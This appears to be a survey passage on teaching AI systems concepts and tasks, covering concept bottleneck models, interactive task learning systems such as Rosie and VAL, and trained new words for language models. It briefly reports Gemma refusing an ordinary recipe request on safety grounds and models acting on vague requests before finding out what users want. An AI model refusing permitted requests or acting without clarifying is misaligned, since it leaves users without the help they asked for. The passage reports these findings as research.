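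Breaking a concept into parts helps when people change their minds. In an example from Simard and colleagues, someone teaching a system to recognise web pages about gardening first includes botanical gardens, then decides to leave them out. If she made "botanical gardens" a separate part from the start, she can detach it in one step, whereas with a single set of labels she has to find and relabel all those pages. Ruth could similarly build "urgent" from "somebody loses money" and "somebody misses a deadline", then add "an applicant is distressed" after she moves to admissions, without changing her old labels.

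People can also look for cases that a random sample would probably miss. A teacher building a recipe classifier might search for "source of proteins" and discover recipes for insects. Simard and colleagues argue for these methods mainly by analogy with programming, where engineers manage large problems by dividing them up. Their position paper doesn't measure how much better people teach this way.

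*Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) reports measurements for a method in which the system proposes features and the person accepts or rejects them. Its main example is medical records, which contain hundreds of codes for diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures. A doctor thinks in broader terms, such as "anxiety". She starts the concept with one obvious code, "generalized anxiety", and the system suggests others, such as particular anti-anxiety drugs.

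To choose a suggestion, the system first ranks codes by how much adding each one to the concept would improve its prediction of some outcome, such as which drug a patient will need. From the top 5%, it picks the code the doctor seems most likely to accept, judging by how often it appears in the same records as codes she has already accepted. The second step is needed because adding a code for insomnia to "anxiety", for example, might improve the prediction but change the concept from what the doctor means by it.

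After ten suggestions per concept, the learned concepts matched the intended ones with an accuracy of 0.78 on the medical records, against 0.65 for the next best method. On restaurant reviews, the accuracies were 0.71 and 0.61. However, restricting the system to readable concepts made it worse at predicting whether a restaurant had good ratings. Its accuracy was 0.78, while an unrestricted model reached 0.94.

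The users in these tests were simulated, and they accepted every suggestion that belonged to the intended concept and rejected the rest. Another version of the work, *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, adds a session with a practising psychiatrist. Most of the psychiatrist's decisions were "almost instantaneous", but some suggestions were clearly related to the concept without obviously being part of it, such as type II diabetes for "overweight". The finished definition of "overweight" included two codes for diabetes and one for a diabetes drug, so a slim patient with diabetes could count as overweight.

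Language models make these suggestions much easier to produce. The 2020 system had to learn from patient records that two drugs belonged together, which a language model has already learned in training. In 2023, Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues used GPT-3 to write the list of concepts for image classifiers, so nobody had to label images with them. If a language model proposes the parts of "urgent", Ruth's main job is to reject the ones that don't belong. The psychiatrist's session suggests that this will be hard when a proposal is nearly right, and better language models will make more proposals of this kind.

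Some features are difficult to put into words. Andreea Bobu and colleagues worked on this problem with robot arms in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021). Suppose a robot is carrying a cup of coffee across a desk, and its owner keeps pushing the arm away from her laptop. If the robot has features for the cup's height and tilt but not for its distance from the laptop, it can only attribute her pushes to a preference about height or tilt, and it will learn the wrong goal.

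In Bobu and colleagues' method, the robot first checks how well its existing features explain a person's push. If they explain it badly, she teaches the missing feature separately by guiding the arm along several paths. Each path starts where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, and ends where it is weak. The robot trains a small neural network whose output falls along each path. It then goes back to the pushes to work out how much she cares about the new feature. The person can therefore teach the robot a distinction herself, whereas a programmer had to build the one that mattered into the simulated mazes in the previous section.

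### Correcting a concept inside the model

The methods so far change what a system learns. A concept bottleneck model also lets a person correct the concepts it predicts for a particular case. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network in two parts. The first predicts a list of named concepts from the raw input, and the second computes the answer from those predictions alone.

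For a knee x-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and the answer is a grade for how severe the arthritis is. If the model mistakes a flaw in the image for a bone spur, a radiologist can set "bone spur" to "absent", and the second part recalculates the grade. A similar model of Ruth's inbox might predict "money at stake" and "deadline before next working day". If the deadline is wrong, she could correct it and see the message move.

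Bottleneck models, which base their predictions only on named concepts, were about as accurate as an ordinary network on 36,369 x-rays. On photographs of 200 bird species, they misidentified between 19.9% and 24.3%, while the ordinary network misidentified 17.5%. In the x-ray task, correcting two concepts to their true values reduced the typical error in the arthritis grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. But these corrections came from the dataset's labels, so the experiment shows how much corrections would help if an expert never made a mistake.

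Named concepts can also protect against the kind of mistake the assistant made with outside senders. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared in one type of place, then switched the places for the test. The ordinary network's error rose to 62.7%, compared with 48.2% for the best bottleneck models. Many species have black wings, so black wings appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made the bottleneck models less likely to associate them with any one background.

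A correction of this kind affects only one case. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) adds a memory that saves each correction a person makes to a concept, together with the network's internal representation of the input. If a later input has a representation close enough to a saved one, the system applies the same correction automatically. The memory can also flag inputs that resemble past mistakes, so that a person checks those first.

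On the bird photographs, reusing corrections raised accuracy from 64.8% to 69.1% overall, and from 5.0% to 88.7% on the images where the system applied a correction. The test images were blurred, recoloured or otherwise altered copies of the photographs used for the corrections, which makes the second figure less impressive. In a harder test, the system had to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even after the researchers had removed most examples of one digit from the training data. Corrections made on one set of images raised accuracy on a different set from 91.2% to 94.0%. The researchers simulated these corrections too.

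Further training on the same corrected examples did better on the birds, reaching 74.7%. But a person can look through the memory and delete a bad correction, whereas further training spreads the correction across the whole network.

It is tricky to decide how similar two cases must be before the system reuses a correction. If Ruth corrected the deadline on a message from the pension fund, she would want the system to apply the correction to the fund's next demand for a missing payment but not to its newsletter.

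### When a concept carries more than its name

Corrections work properly only if the number labelled "deadline" represents a deadline and nothing else. When it doesn't, researchers call the problem concept leakage, and it can happen even when the concept predictions look accurate.

Suppose the first part of Ruth's model gives each concept a value between 0 and 1, and a screen shows her "deadline: yes" for anything above 0.5. If the whole network is trained together to predict her urgent labels, it may learn to output 0.9 for deadlines in messages from outside the hospital and 0.7 for deadlines in messages from inside. Ruth sees "yes" for both and thinks the number is only about deadlines, but the second part can use the difference to apply the outsider rule again. If she corrects a missed deadline by setting the value to 1, the second part may treat the message as if it came from outside.

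Training pushes the network to do this most strongly when the list of concepts is incomplete. If a message can be urgent for a reason that none of the named concepts covers, the network can only reduce its errors by encoding the missing information in the concepts it has. Koh and colleagues consider giving the network a separate route from the input to the answer for such information. But then Ruth's correction to a concept might not have its full effect, because the separate route could carry its own version of that concept.

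How much room there is for leakage depends on the training. When both parts are trained together, the network minimises

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

and λ sets how strictly the concepts must match their labels. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) acknowledges that its own results depend heavily on this choice. In one of Koh and colleagues' x-ray models, λ was only 0.01, and replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly worse. That is what one would expect if the second part had come to rely on something other than the concepts' official meanings.

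A developer can instead train the two parts separately, with the second part learning from the true concept values. The second part then can't learn a private code from the first part's outputs, because it isn't trained on them. On the x-rays, the separately trained model was slightly less accurate before any corrections (a typical error of 0.435, compared with 0.418) but the most accurate once all ten concepts had been corrected.

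However, separate training doesn't ensure that the first part learns the right concept. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, so if most crows had black wings, all crows were labelled as having them. A network could therefore score perfectly on "black wings" by recognising the species, without looking at the wings. It would mislabel a crow whose wings weren't black, but a test set labelled in the same way wouldn't reveal the error.

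An assistant built on a language model could reduce the room for hidden codes by writing "deadline: yes" in plain words and having a separate step decide from those words alone whether the message is urgent. A plain "yes" can't encode the difference between 0.7 and 0.9. The answer could still be wrong if the assistant has learned to write "deadline: yes" whenever a message comes from a bank. To find out, Ruth would have to check its answers on bank messages that have no deadline.

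## How can people teach words and tasks by instructing a system as it works?

Labels and corrections can teach Ruth's assistant how to sort her mail, but not what to do with a message once it reaches the top. For that, she would more naturally give an instruction. Suppose she types "Escalate the pension fund's message", and the assistant doesn't know what she means by "escalate". It asks, and she tells it to forward the message to her deputy and set a reminder for the deadline. It does both while she watches, and the next time she uses the word, it doesn't have to ask.

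Researchers call this interactive task learning. The system learns a whole task, including the words for it, by acting in its surroundings and talking to a teacher. In *Characteristics of the Learning Problem in Situated Interactive Task Learning*, Laird, Mohan and colleagues focus on lessons in which the teacher and the system are in the same situation and can see the same objects. The teacher can point at things, and she only has to deal with the case in front of her, not describe the task in general. She doesn't need to remember what the system already knows, because it asks about any word or step it is missing.

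A teacher can give the learner a goal and let it work out the steps, or give it the steps, as in a recipe. Laird and colleagues point out that a learner given only the steps lacks the reason for them, so a small change can make it fail. If Ruth's deputy is on holiday, an assistant that learned "escalate" as "forward to the deputy" will send the message to someone who won't read it. If it had learned that the goal is for someone who can act to see the message before the deadline, it could look for another colleague.

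### One lesson with Rosie

Rosie is an agent that learns this way. It runs on Soar, a general-purpose architecture that combines if-then rules with separate memories for facts and past experiences. In its early lessons, it controlled a robot arm above a table of foam blocks, with corners designated as a pantry, a stove, a dishwasher and a garbage bin. It could pick things up and put them down, and it had general categories for colour, size and shape, but it had no words for particular colours, sizes or shapes.

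Mohan, Mininger and colleagues (2025), in *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction*, follow a lesson that starts with the command "Store the orange triangle". (The work dates from 2012, although the paper went online in 2025.)

1. Rosie doesn't know "orange", so it asks what kind of property the word describes. The instructor answers that it is a colour, selects an orange object in the camera picture and says "This is orange". Rosie creates an internal symbol for the new colour, links the word to it, and uses the object as its first example.
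2. It now knows which block the instructor means, but not what "store" means, so it asks for the goal. The goal is for the triangle to be in the pantry.
3. "In" is also new. Rosie puts the question about the goal on hold, learns "in" from an example on the table, and then returns to the goal.
4. It still doesn't know how to reach the goal, so it asks what to do. The instructor tells it to pick up the triangle and then to put it in the pantry, and Rosie carries out each step as it hears it.
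5. Once the triangle is in the pantry, Rosie goes back over the episode in memory, simulates the steps, and works out which conditions made each one useful. It saves the result as rules.

The system's definition of "store" has an empty slot in place of the orange triangle. The word now means that whatever object the instructor names should end up in the pantry, so the instructor doesn't have to teach it again for the next block.

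Later lessons can build on earlier ones. *A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction* (Mohan, Kirk and Laird, 2016) describes teaching a system called Rosie to "store" an object, which requires the object to be in the pantry and the door to be shut at the end. Rosie learns to open the pantry, move the object inside and close the pantry, where "move" is itself a task that people can teach it. In a simulation of the table, Rosie could store any of the objects after one lesson, and it skipped opening the pantry if it was already open. It also left unnecessary steps out of what it learned, such as when the instructor first put a cylinder in the wrong place while teaching "move".

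In the 2012 tests, Rosie needed an average of one example per colour to get every colour right, and 1.26 examples per command for verbs. Shapes took about 13 examples each, and it still got 4% wrong. Rosie learned very quickly, but the tests used only four colours, two sizes and four shapes, and the designers had already chosen which properties it could measure. Nobody could have taught it "fragile" because it had no way to measure fragility, just as Ruth couldn't teach "urgent" to a system that only looked at the words of a message.

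### The forerunner

Rosie grew out of Instructo-Soar, a system from the early 1990s that learned in a simple world of blocks, tables, magnets and a light. In *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, Huffman and Laird list 11 requirements for an agent that people can teach in conversation, and count seven that Instructo-Soar met at least partly. It could accept an unknown command at any point, even in the middle of a lesson about something else. A teacher could therefore teach a task with six basic steps in more than 100 ways, depending on how she grouped the steps.

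The system could also learn about situations that hadn't come up yet. While teaching it to grasp a nonmetal block, the instructor could add that it should fetch the magnet if the block were metal. It could learn what an action does (pushing the red button turns on the light), which of two methods to prefer, and what never to do.

When an instructor told Instructo-Soar never to grasp green blocks, it asked why. If she said "Trust me", it learned to avoid grasping green blocks. If she said that green blocks were explosive, it learned to avoid grasping anything explosive. When she later said that blue blocks were explosive too, it avoided grasping them without being told to.

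Both systems could learn a task from so few examples because they used their existing knowledge to explain why an instruction worked. Huffman and Laird give the example of a robot that is told to fetch a red block to hold a door open. If the robot only memorises the instruction, it will look for a red block every time. If it can explain why the block holds the door, it will learn that the object must be heavy enough and that its colour doesn't matter. This depends on the right background knowledge. When the researchers removed some of Instructo-Soar's, it needed more instruction and learned less well.

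### Why rigid language held these systems back

These systems relied on hand-built grammars and dictionaries to turn sentences into commands. People had to phrase things the way the system expected, and a synonym or a typo could stop the lesson. In *VAL*, Lawley and MacLellan (2024) quote a tic-tac-toe lesson in which Rosie asks for the "verb and parameter arguments" of a move, and the teacher has to know that "move 1 to 2" is a suitable answer. They conclude that such systems worked only for people in the laboratory who had learned the system's peculiar syntax.

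Lindes and Skiker (2025), in *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World*, reach much the same conclusion about older systems and propose using a language model as a translator. A Soar agent would still control their imagined kitchen robot, and could check each translation against its knowledge of the kitchen or ask the cook before acting. They support the proposal with simple trials in ChatGPT, not with a working robot.

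VAL, short for Verbal Apprentice Learner, is a working system with a similar division of labour, though it operates in a cooking video game. If someone tells it to turn the pot on after putting an onion "in there", one call to a language model splits the sentence into steps, puts them in order and replaces "there" with the pot. Another call matches each step to an action VAL already has, and a third picks out the objects involved. If nothing matches a step, VAL asks the person how to do it and processes the answer in the same way. It keeps asking until every step is reduced to the two actions it started with, moving somewhere and pressing the space bar.

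The result is a tree in which "cook" branches into getting an onion, putting it in the pot and turning the pot on, and each of those branches into moves and key presses. The language model names the new task and decides which parts can vary, so that a lesson about onions can also apply to tomatoes. It does not help carry out the finished tree. Lawley and MacLellan limited its role partly because, when they let a model handle the whole task, it invented actions such as washing a knife in a game that has no washing. They were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models would probably make fewer such mistakes. Even with a better model, a readable tree is useful because a person can check it before the system acts on it.

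In a user study, 12 people tried to teach VAL to make and deliver onion soup. Nine succeeded, two got as far as cooking the soup, and one didn't complete any part of the task. Software crashes stopped two of the three who failed.

| Job for the language model | How often users approved the result |
|---|---|
| Splitting a command into steps | 93% |
| Matching a step to a known action | 82% with GPT-3.5, 97% with GPT-4 |
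| Choosing the objects | 88% |
| Deciding which parts can vary | 81% |

Most participants felt they could speak naturally, but when two of them began with "I want to teach you to…", VAL treated "teach" as the action to perform. Many found it tedious to confirm every step, and ten of the 12 used the undo button. All the participants had a lot of programming experience, so the study doesn't show that someone like Ruth could teach VAL. A follow-up, *Improving Interface Design in Interactive Task Learning for Hierarchical Tasks* (2024), used data from people's interactions with VAL to design prototypes of a new interface.

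VAL also couldn't learn conditions, although Instructo-Soar could already do so in the 1990s. Ruth could have taught VAL to escalate a message, but not to escalate it only if the deadline fell before her next working day.

### Telling and showing

Some skills are hard to break into steps. Most drivers can say that they slow down before a bend, but not by how much. They could demonstrate instead, but then the learner has to guess which details matter. The system in *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) uses instructions to determine the structure of the agent's policy (the rule that turns what it observes into actions) and demonstrations to determine the numbers in it.

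For example, if someone says "try to stay in the middle of the road", a language model writes a small program in which steering depends on the car's position and direction relative to the road ahead. The instruction doesn't specify how sharply this person likes to steer, so the program has adjustable weights, which the system trains to reproduce the person's driving demonstrations. After each new instruction, the language model rewrites the program and the system retrains it on all the demonstrations. The system also shows the person a summary of the strategy in English.

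The researchers compared two groups of 17 people, most of whom had little or no experience of developing AI. Everyone taught an agent to drive in a racing game. One group used InterPReT, while the other could only give demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. People could give as many demonstrations as they liked and decided when to stop.

On the track used for teaching, the two groups' agents drove at similar average speeds, 51.5 and 49.6. The participants themselves had to reach 42 to pass the practice laps. But the InterPReT group had used 44% less demonstration data, and its agents coped better with changed conditions. They were about 8 points faster each on new tracks and from awkward starting positions, and about 11 points faster when the researchers added random errors to the controls. With so few participants, each of these three differences was only just statistically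 significant.

Removing either the instructions or the program structure from InterPReT made its agents do worse, so both seem to have contributed. Participants rated InterPReT and the other method as equally easy to use, but they did not expect InterPReT's agents to do any better on new tracks, which suggests that people find it hard to judge how well their teaching will carry over.

The summaries also gave people words they could use in their instructions. One participant read that the agent's speed depended on a quantity called "border", which marked sharp corners, and then used the term to teach more precisely, instructing the agent to accelerate when "border" was below 0.4.

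An agent taught with InterPReT can't drive better than its teacher. If the teacher says "go fast" but drives slowly, the agent learns that slow speed as the meaning of "fast". It can't follow an instruction like "go faster than my demonstrations", because all its weights come from those demonstrations.

### Correcting a chain of beliefs

TeachMe, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, let people correct what it treated as true about the world. *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes a language model that answers a question by finding statements that would imply the answer. The system then checks each statement by querying the same model about whether the statement is true, and shows the user the best chain it found.

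In the main example, a user asks TeachMe whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answers yes, reasoning that magnets attract magnetic metals and that a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replies that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe answers yes again, but its reasoning now includes the false statement that magnets attract copper. The user marks that statement as false, and TeachMe changes its answer to no.

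TeachMe saves both corrections as sentences in a memory outside the model, which never changes. When somebody later asks about a copper pan, TeachMe searches the memory for sentences that share words with the question, finds the one about magnets and copper, and answers correctly the first time. *Towards teachable reasoning systems* (Dalvi Mishra, 2023) presents this as a way for systems to learn from conversation with their users instead of only from training on large datasets.

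The researchers first simulated a teacher who supplied the key fact whenever TeachMe got a practice question wrong. This raised its accuracy on new questions from 72.6% to 77.0% in one set and from 73.6% to 75.9% in another. Then eight people from the researchers' organisation each corrected TeachMe's reasoning on five questions, which took about 19 minutes. On 26 other questions about the same five facts, TeachMe's average score rose from 38% to 55%. The researchers had picked facts that it struggled with, which left plenty of room for improvement.

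These scores are weak evidence about today's models, but the errors show how this kind of teaching can fail. In 27 of the 50 the researchers examined, the fact TeachMe needed was in memory but the search failed to find it. Retrieving irrelevant facts could also cause errors. TeachMe had correctly answered that salmon breathe water through gills, but it switched its answer to penguins after retrieving a user's statement that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns.

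Storing corrections as text outside an unchanged model is similar to how commercial assistants now keep users' preferences. Newer studies look at how best to instruct agents built on language models. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) reports an experiment with 43 tasks described in ordinary language. Agents completed 76.7% of them without a demonstration, 86.0% with a plain list of someone's actions, and 90.7% when the list grouped those actions under labelled subgoals, much as VAL's tree does. However, agents completed only two more tasks with the grouped list than with the plain one, and demonstrations didn't help when the task description was already precise.

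Current models understand free-form instructions far better than Rosie did, but they may be worse at knowing when to ask. When Rosie encountered an unknown word, it couldn't continue until it had an answer. A language model can guess a plausible meaning for almost any word, so it might take "escalate" to mean forwarding the message to Ruth's boss and never find out that she meant her deputy.

*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) tested whether models could work out what users wanted in simulated conversations about shopping, coding and office work. (A POMDP is a formal model of acting on incomplete information.) The users began with vague or shifting requests. The models often acted too soon, and on average identified the intended task only 22–32% of the time. People in the same position managed 48%, so the requests were hard for people too. Further training improved the models,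 but they still did worse than people.

### Inspection, generalisation and conflict

| System | What a person can inspect | How far a lesson generalises | What happens when lessons conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructo-Soar | Rules it has guessed, which it submits to the teacher in English | To situations that its explanation covers | It asks which of two methods to prefer, but can't learn an exception to a rule |
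| Rosie | Its answers to questions about what it has learned | To other objects, places and games | It assumes that every instruction is correct |
| VAL | The tasks it knows and the steps in each | To other objects in the same role | The user can undo recent steps; a second task with the same name gets a number |
| InterPReT | A summary of the agent's strategy | To new tracks and starting positions | It rebuilds the program from all the instructions, and demonstrations set the numbers |
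| TeachMe | The reasoning behind an answer and the stored corrections | To questions for which it retrieves the right fact | It keeps both statements |

Reading a lesson is more useful in some of these systems than in others. VAL carries out the same tree that the user can inspect, so the user can see what VAL will do. InterPReT's summary describes the program's structure but not its trained weights, so a user might learn from it that the car slows down for corners but not by how much. TeachMe's stored sentences are the easiest to read, but as the penguin example shows, it is hard to predict how a sentence will affect an answer.

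Rosie can apply its lessons widely, though within a small world. It can use "three in a row", learned for tic-tac-toe, in other games because it stores the idea separately from the game. Less structured systems find it harder to combine familiar parts in new ways. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls this an open challenge and cites a 2025 test in which leading language models reached only about 75% coverage. Models from late 2026 may well do better.

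It is uncertain how well these lessons would carry over to everyday work. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) notes that systems like VAL work best in software or simulations. That might suit Ruth, whose assistant works entirely in software. Laird and colleagues argue that such an assistant can learn more from each example than a robot can, because it is less uncertain about what it sees and what its actions will do.

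All five systems are weakest at handling conflicts, partly because a conflict can mean several things. If Ruth says "Always escalate messages from the pension fund" and later "Don't escalate the pension fund's newsletter", she probably wants to keep the first rule and add an exception. If she instead says "Don't escalate messages from the pension fund", she may have changed her mind, or she may mean only this week. Instructo-Soar couldn't handle even exceptions; after "Never grasp red blocks", it had no way to learn that red blocks with safety signs were fine. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that TeachMe needs a way to notice and repair contradictions, which can also arise when users hold different beliefs.

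InterPReT has the simplest remedy for an old instruction that causes problems. A person can delete it, and the system will rebuild the policy without it. But the person first has to realise that the old instruction is the cause, and Ruth may not remember what she told her assistant months ago.

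## How can a new concept be added to a language model as a new word?

Ruth taught her assistant "escalate" by giving it an explanation that it could store as text. Researchers have also tried adding words to the language model itself, a method they call neologism learning. They make up a word (a neologism), such as "~urgent", and train the numbers that represent it until the model gives the right kind of answer to prompts containing the word.

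### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and AI models lack words for many of each other's concepts. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that surprised expert players, perhaps because it was responding to a pattern that people had never noticed. Other researchers later extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, so people can learn at least some machine concepts. A person could train a new word to tell a model what she means, or train one on a pattern in the model's behaviour and study what the word does to learn about the model's concept.

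One objection is that existing words are enough, because a long description can express any concept. Hewitt and his co-authors reply that long descriptions are awkward to repeat and hard to combine. English speakers can form "houseboat" and "courthouse" from "house", but would struggle to do the same with a paragraph defining a house. Another objection is that models' concepts will converge with people's as models grow. Hewitt and his co-authors expect the gap to widen instead, because a model that outperforms people will have concepts that people don't.

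They tried three words on Gemma, Google's family of open models. In one test, they asked for answers within a length range, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met the limits when the request used the ordinary word "ensure", but often did when a trained word replaced it. In another, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would find a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. A word trained to mean "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

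The researchers used the third word to find out what Gemma itself counted as good, so they trained the word on answers that Gemma had rated highly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" this word, Gemma refused, on the grounds that unsafe recipes could cause harm. Gemma had often rated refusals lowest.

### How the training works

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) developed the method and tested it more thoroughly in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. For example, they teach a word for short answers as follows.

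1. They add a new token to the model's vocabulary and give it the embedding of an existing word that has little to do with the concept, such as "accurate".
2. They collect questions and pair two answers to each. One shows the concept, and the other is the kind of answer the model would normally give.
3. They add a request containing the new word to each question, such as "Give me a ~short answer."
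4. They freeze the rest of the model and adjust only the new embedding, so that the model becomes more likely to give the short answer and less likely to give the normal one.

Since nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as it did before whenever the prompt doesn't contain the new word.

In the training objective, x is the prompt with the new word in it, y⁺ is the answer that shows the concept, and y⁻ is the normal answer. The probability that the model gives answer y is p(y | x), and p₀(y | x) is the same probability before training. Training changes an answer's log-probability by

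gain(y) = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)

The loss for one example, slightly rearranged, is then

loss = −log σ(β × [gain(y⁺) − gain(y⁻)]) − log σ(β × gain(y⁺))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a given gain. Training adjusts the embedding to minimize the average loss over all the examples.

An example with invented numbers shows why the loss has two terms. Before training, both gains are zero and the loss is 1.39. With β at 0.2, a gain of 10 for the short answer and −10 for the normal one lower the loss to 0.15. If the gains are instead −5 and −25, the difference between them is still 20, but both answers have become less likely. The first term is as low as before, but the second is high, so the total is 1.33. A simpler objective, which only makes the desired answers more likely, also worked, but less well.

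### What the words could do

Hewitt and colleagues taught a small model, Gemma 3 4B, seven concepts as new words. They used 2,100 training examples for each concept and tested the words on 100 new questions. They scored each word by how much of the gap it closed between the model's normal answers and the training examples. A score above 100% means the word had a stronger effect than the examples showed. For five of the concepts, they also tried putting ten examples in the prompt instead of training a word.

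| Concept | Normal answers | Training examples | Gap closed by new word | Gap closed by ten examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% | Not reported |
| Short | 787 words | 90 words | 105% | Not reported |
| Single sentence | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% | 71% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% | 13% |
| Flattery | 1.6 out of 10 | 8.5 out of 10 | 103% | 30% |
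| Refusal | 1.3 out of 10 | 9.1 out of 10 | 95% | 67% |
| Wrong answers | 1.3 out of 10 | 7.6 out of 10 | 103% | 49% |

The new words clearly worked better than examples in the prompt, but training them also used far more examples. With the same ten examples in the prompt and no training, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, closed 96% of the gap on average, compared with 46% for Gemma. Current models may therefore have little need for trained words when the concepts are this simple.

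The new words also worked for more unusual concepts, such as references to islands. One training answer for this concept, responding to a question about how to get promoted, described being surrounded by water with no way to reach the "promotion mainland". The trained word scored 1.89 on a scale from 0 to 2, almost the same as a written description of the concept (1.92).

All of these concepts already had names or short descriptions in English. The researchers produced the training examples by giving a model instructions like "Be as concise as possible." The results therefore show that a new word can represent a concept, but they don't show that a new word was needed.

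Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for "likely" answers, meaning answers that a Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference answer. This concept is a better test because people have no everyday word for it and would struggle to pick out such answers. The new word worked 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt. For short answers, the examples did better, working 92% of the time compared with 74% for the word.

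The researchers also tested requests that combined several concepts. When a request called for an answer that was short, likely and full of numbers, the trained words scored 0.48 and the examples scored 0.39, on a measure that is low if any of the three qualities is missing. Combinations worked less well if the words had been trained in only one sentence. Five of the words from the table, trained this way, closed 101% of the gap in the training sentence, 75% across several phrasings of the request, and 52% when a prompt contained two of them. Longer training with varied phrasings raised the last two figures to 96% and 76%.

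### Asking the model what the word means

The researchers never gave Gemma a definition of the new words, but it could sometimes describe them, which they call self-verbalisation. When they asked about the word for wrong answers, it described such answers as showing "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

A model can easily make up a description, so the researchers tested each one by putting it in the prompt in place of the word and measuring its effect. To produce the full descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini 2.5 Flash turn the replies into an instruction. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 92% for the words themselves.

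The description of the word for frequent use of "like" closed only 32% of the gap. It included an instruction to sound "solitary, introspective, and slightly awkward". Gemma's replies to the questions were probably full of "like" too, because each question asked for an answer in that style. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini was partly imitating the replies instead of summarising their content.

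Single-word synonyms did worse, and even the best one for each concept closed only 39% of the gap on average. Many of them seem to reflect the existing word whose embedding was used to initialize the new one. The new word for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The new word for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated".

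The strangest case was the new word for single-sentence answers, which Gemma defined as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", with "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to questions, Gemma's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same instruction cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

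Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that affects models much as the new word does, though the two seem unrelated to people. An odd word alone doesn't explain the effect, because asking for a "record" answer left the length almost unchanged. But "lack" may not be machine-only, since a person asked for a "lack answer" might also guess that it should leave a lot out, and this informal experiment didn't include people.

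### New words, written instructions and fine-tuning

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) compared new words with fine-tuning and with ordinary instructions. They taught the model Mistral 7B to give answers under 50 words and answers suitable for schoolchildren. A new word required training 4,096 numbers, while the adapter used for fine-tuning required training about 3.4 million. Each pass through the data took about 50 minutes for a word and 80 to 90 minutes for an adapter.

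| Method | Gap closed, short answers | Gap closed, answers for children |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| New word | 95.5% | 69.2% |
| Fine-tuned adapter | −16.5% | 60.3% |
| Both new words together | 84.5% | 23.4% |

The score was negative because the fine-tuned model sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of space. Its median answer closed 86.9% of the gap. Park and colleagues used the same settings for both kinds of training and didn't look for better ones for fine-tuning, so they don't show that new words beat a well-tuned adapter. The written instruction, which required no training, matched the new word on short answers and beat it on answers for children. That supports the objection that existing words are enough, at least for concepts this easy to describe.

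The evidence for trained words is stronger when a request combines several behaviours. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) trained words for behaviours such as answering in Spanish or writing in capitals, and then trained another word to mean "and". They tested it on sets of three behaviours, including some not used to train "and". With the model Qwen3-8B, the trained words satisfied all three requirements 59.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for written instructions and 17.6% for merged adapters. Using trained words and instructions together raised this to 62.9%. Across seven models, trained words alone did worse than instructions on three, but using both beat instructions alone on all seven.

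Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, found a similar advantage over adapters. They taught a small model new operations on digits, such as moving the last digit to the front, so that 472 becomes 247. Each operation had its own new word, made of 20 trained tokens. Adapters and new words were both nearly perfect on the kinds of combination used in training. When the new operation had to be combined with a familiar one that had been left out of that training, the adapters did much worse, while the two new words averaged 72% and 85%. The word that averaged 85% scored only 36% if its training examples had never combined the operation with others.

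### Does the word stand for the concept?

A model can produce the right outputs for a new word even if the word doesn't represent the concept its teacher had in mind. Suppose Ruth's hospital ran its own open model and trained "~urgent" on messages like her first six. The embedding might represent the outsider rule instead of Ruth's concept, and the model could still sort similar messages correctly.

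Earlier research on trained prompts had already found that an embedding's effect can differ from the meaning of the text it most resembles. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) trained numerical prompts to solve tasks while keeping them close to chosen English texts. Prompts close to irrelevant text did about as well as prompts close to a correct description of the task.

Substituting a model's description for the word can show that the description affects the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the description matches what the teacher meant either. The description of the word for wrong answers closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself did. But that description was an instruction to give a random word or a string of characters, or to refuse to engage. Such answers are wrong, but they would be useless to somebody who wanted plausible mistakes for a quiz.

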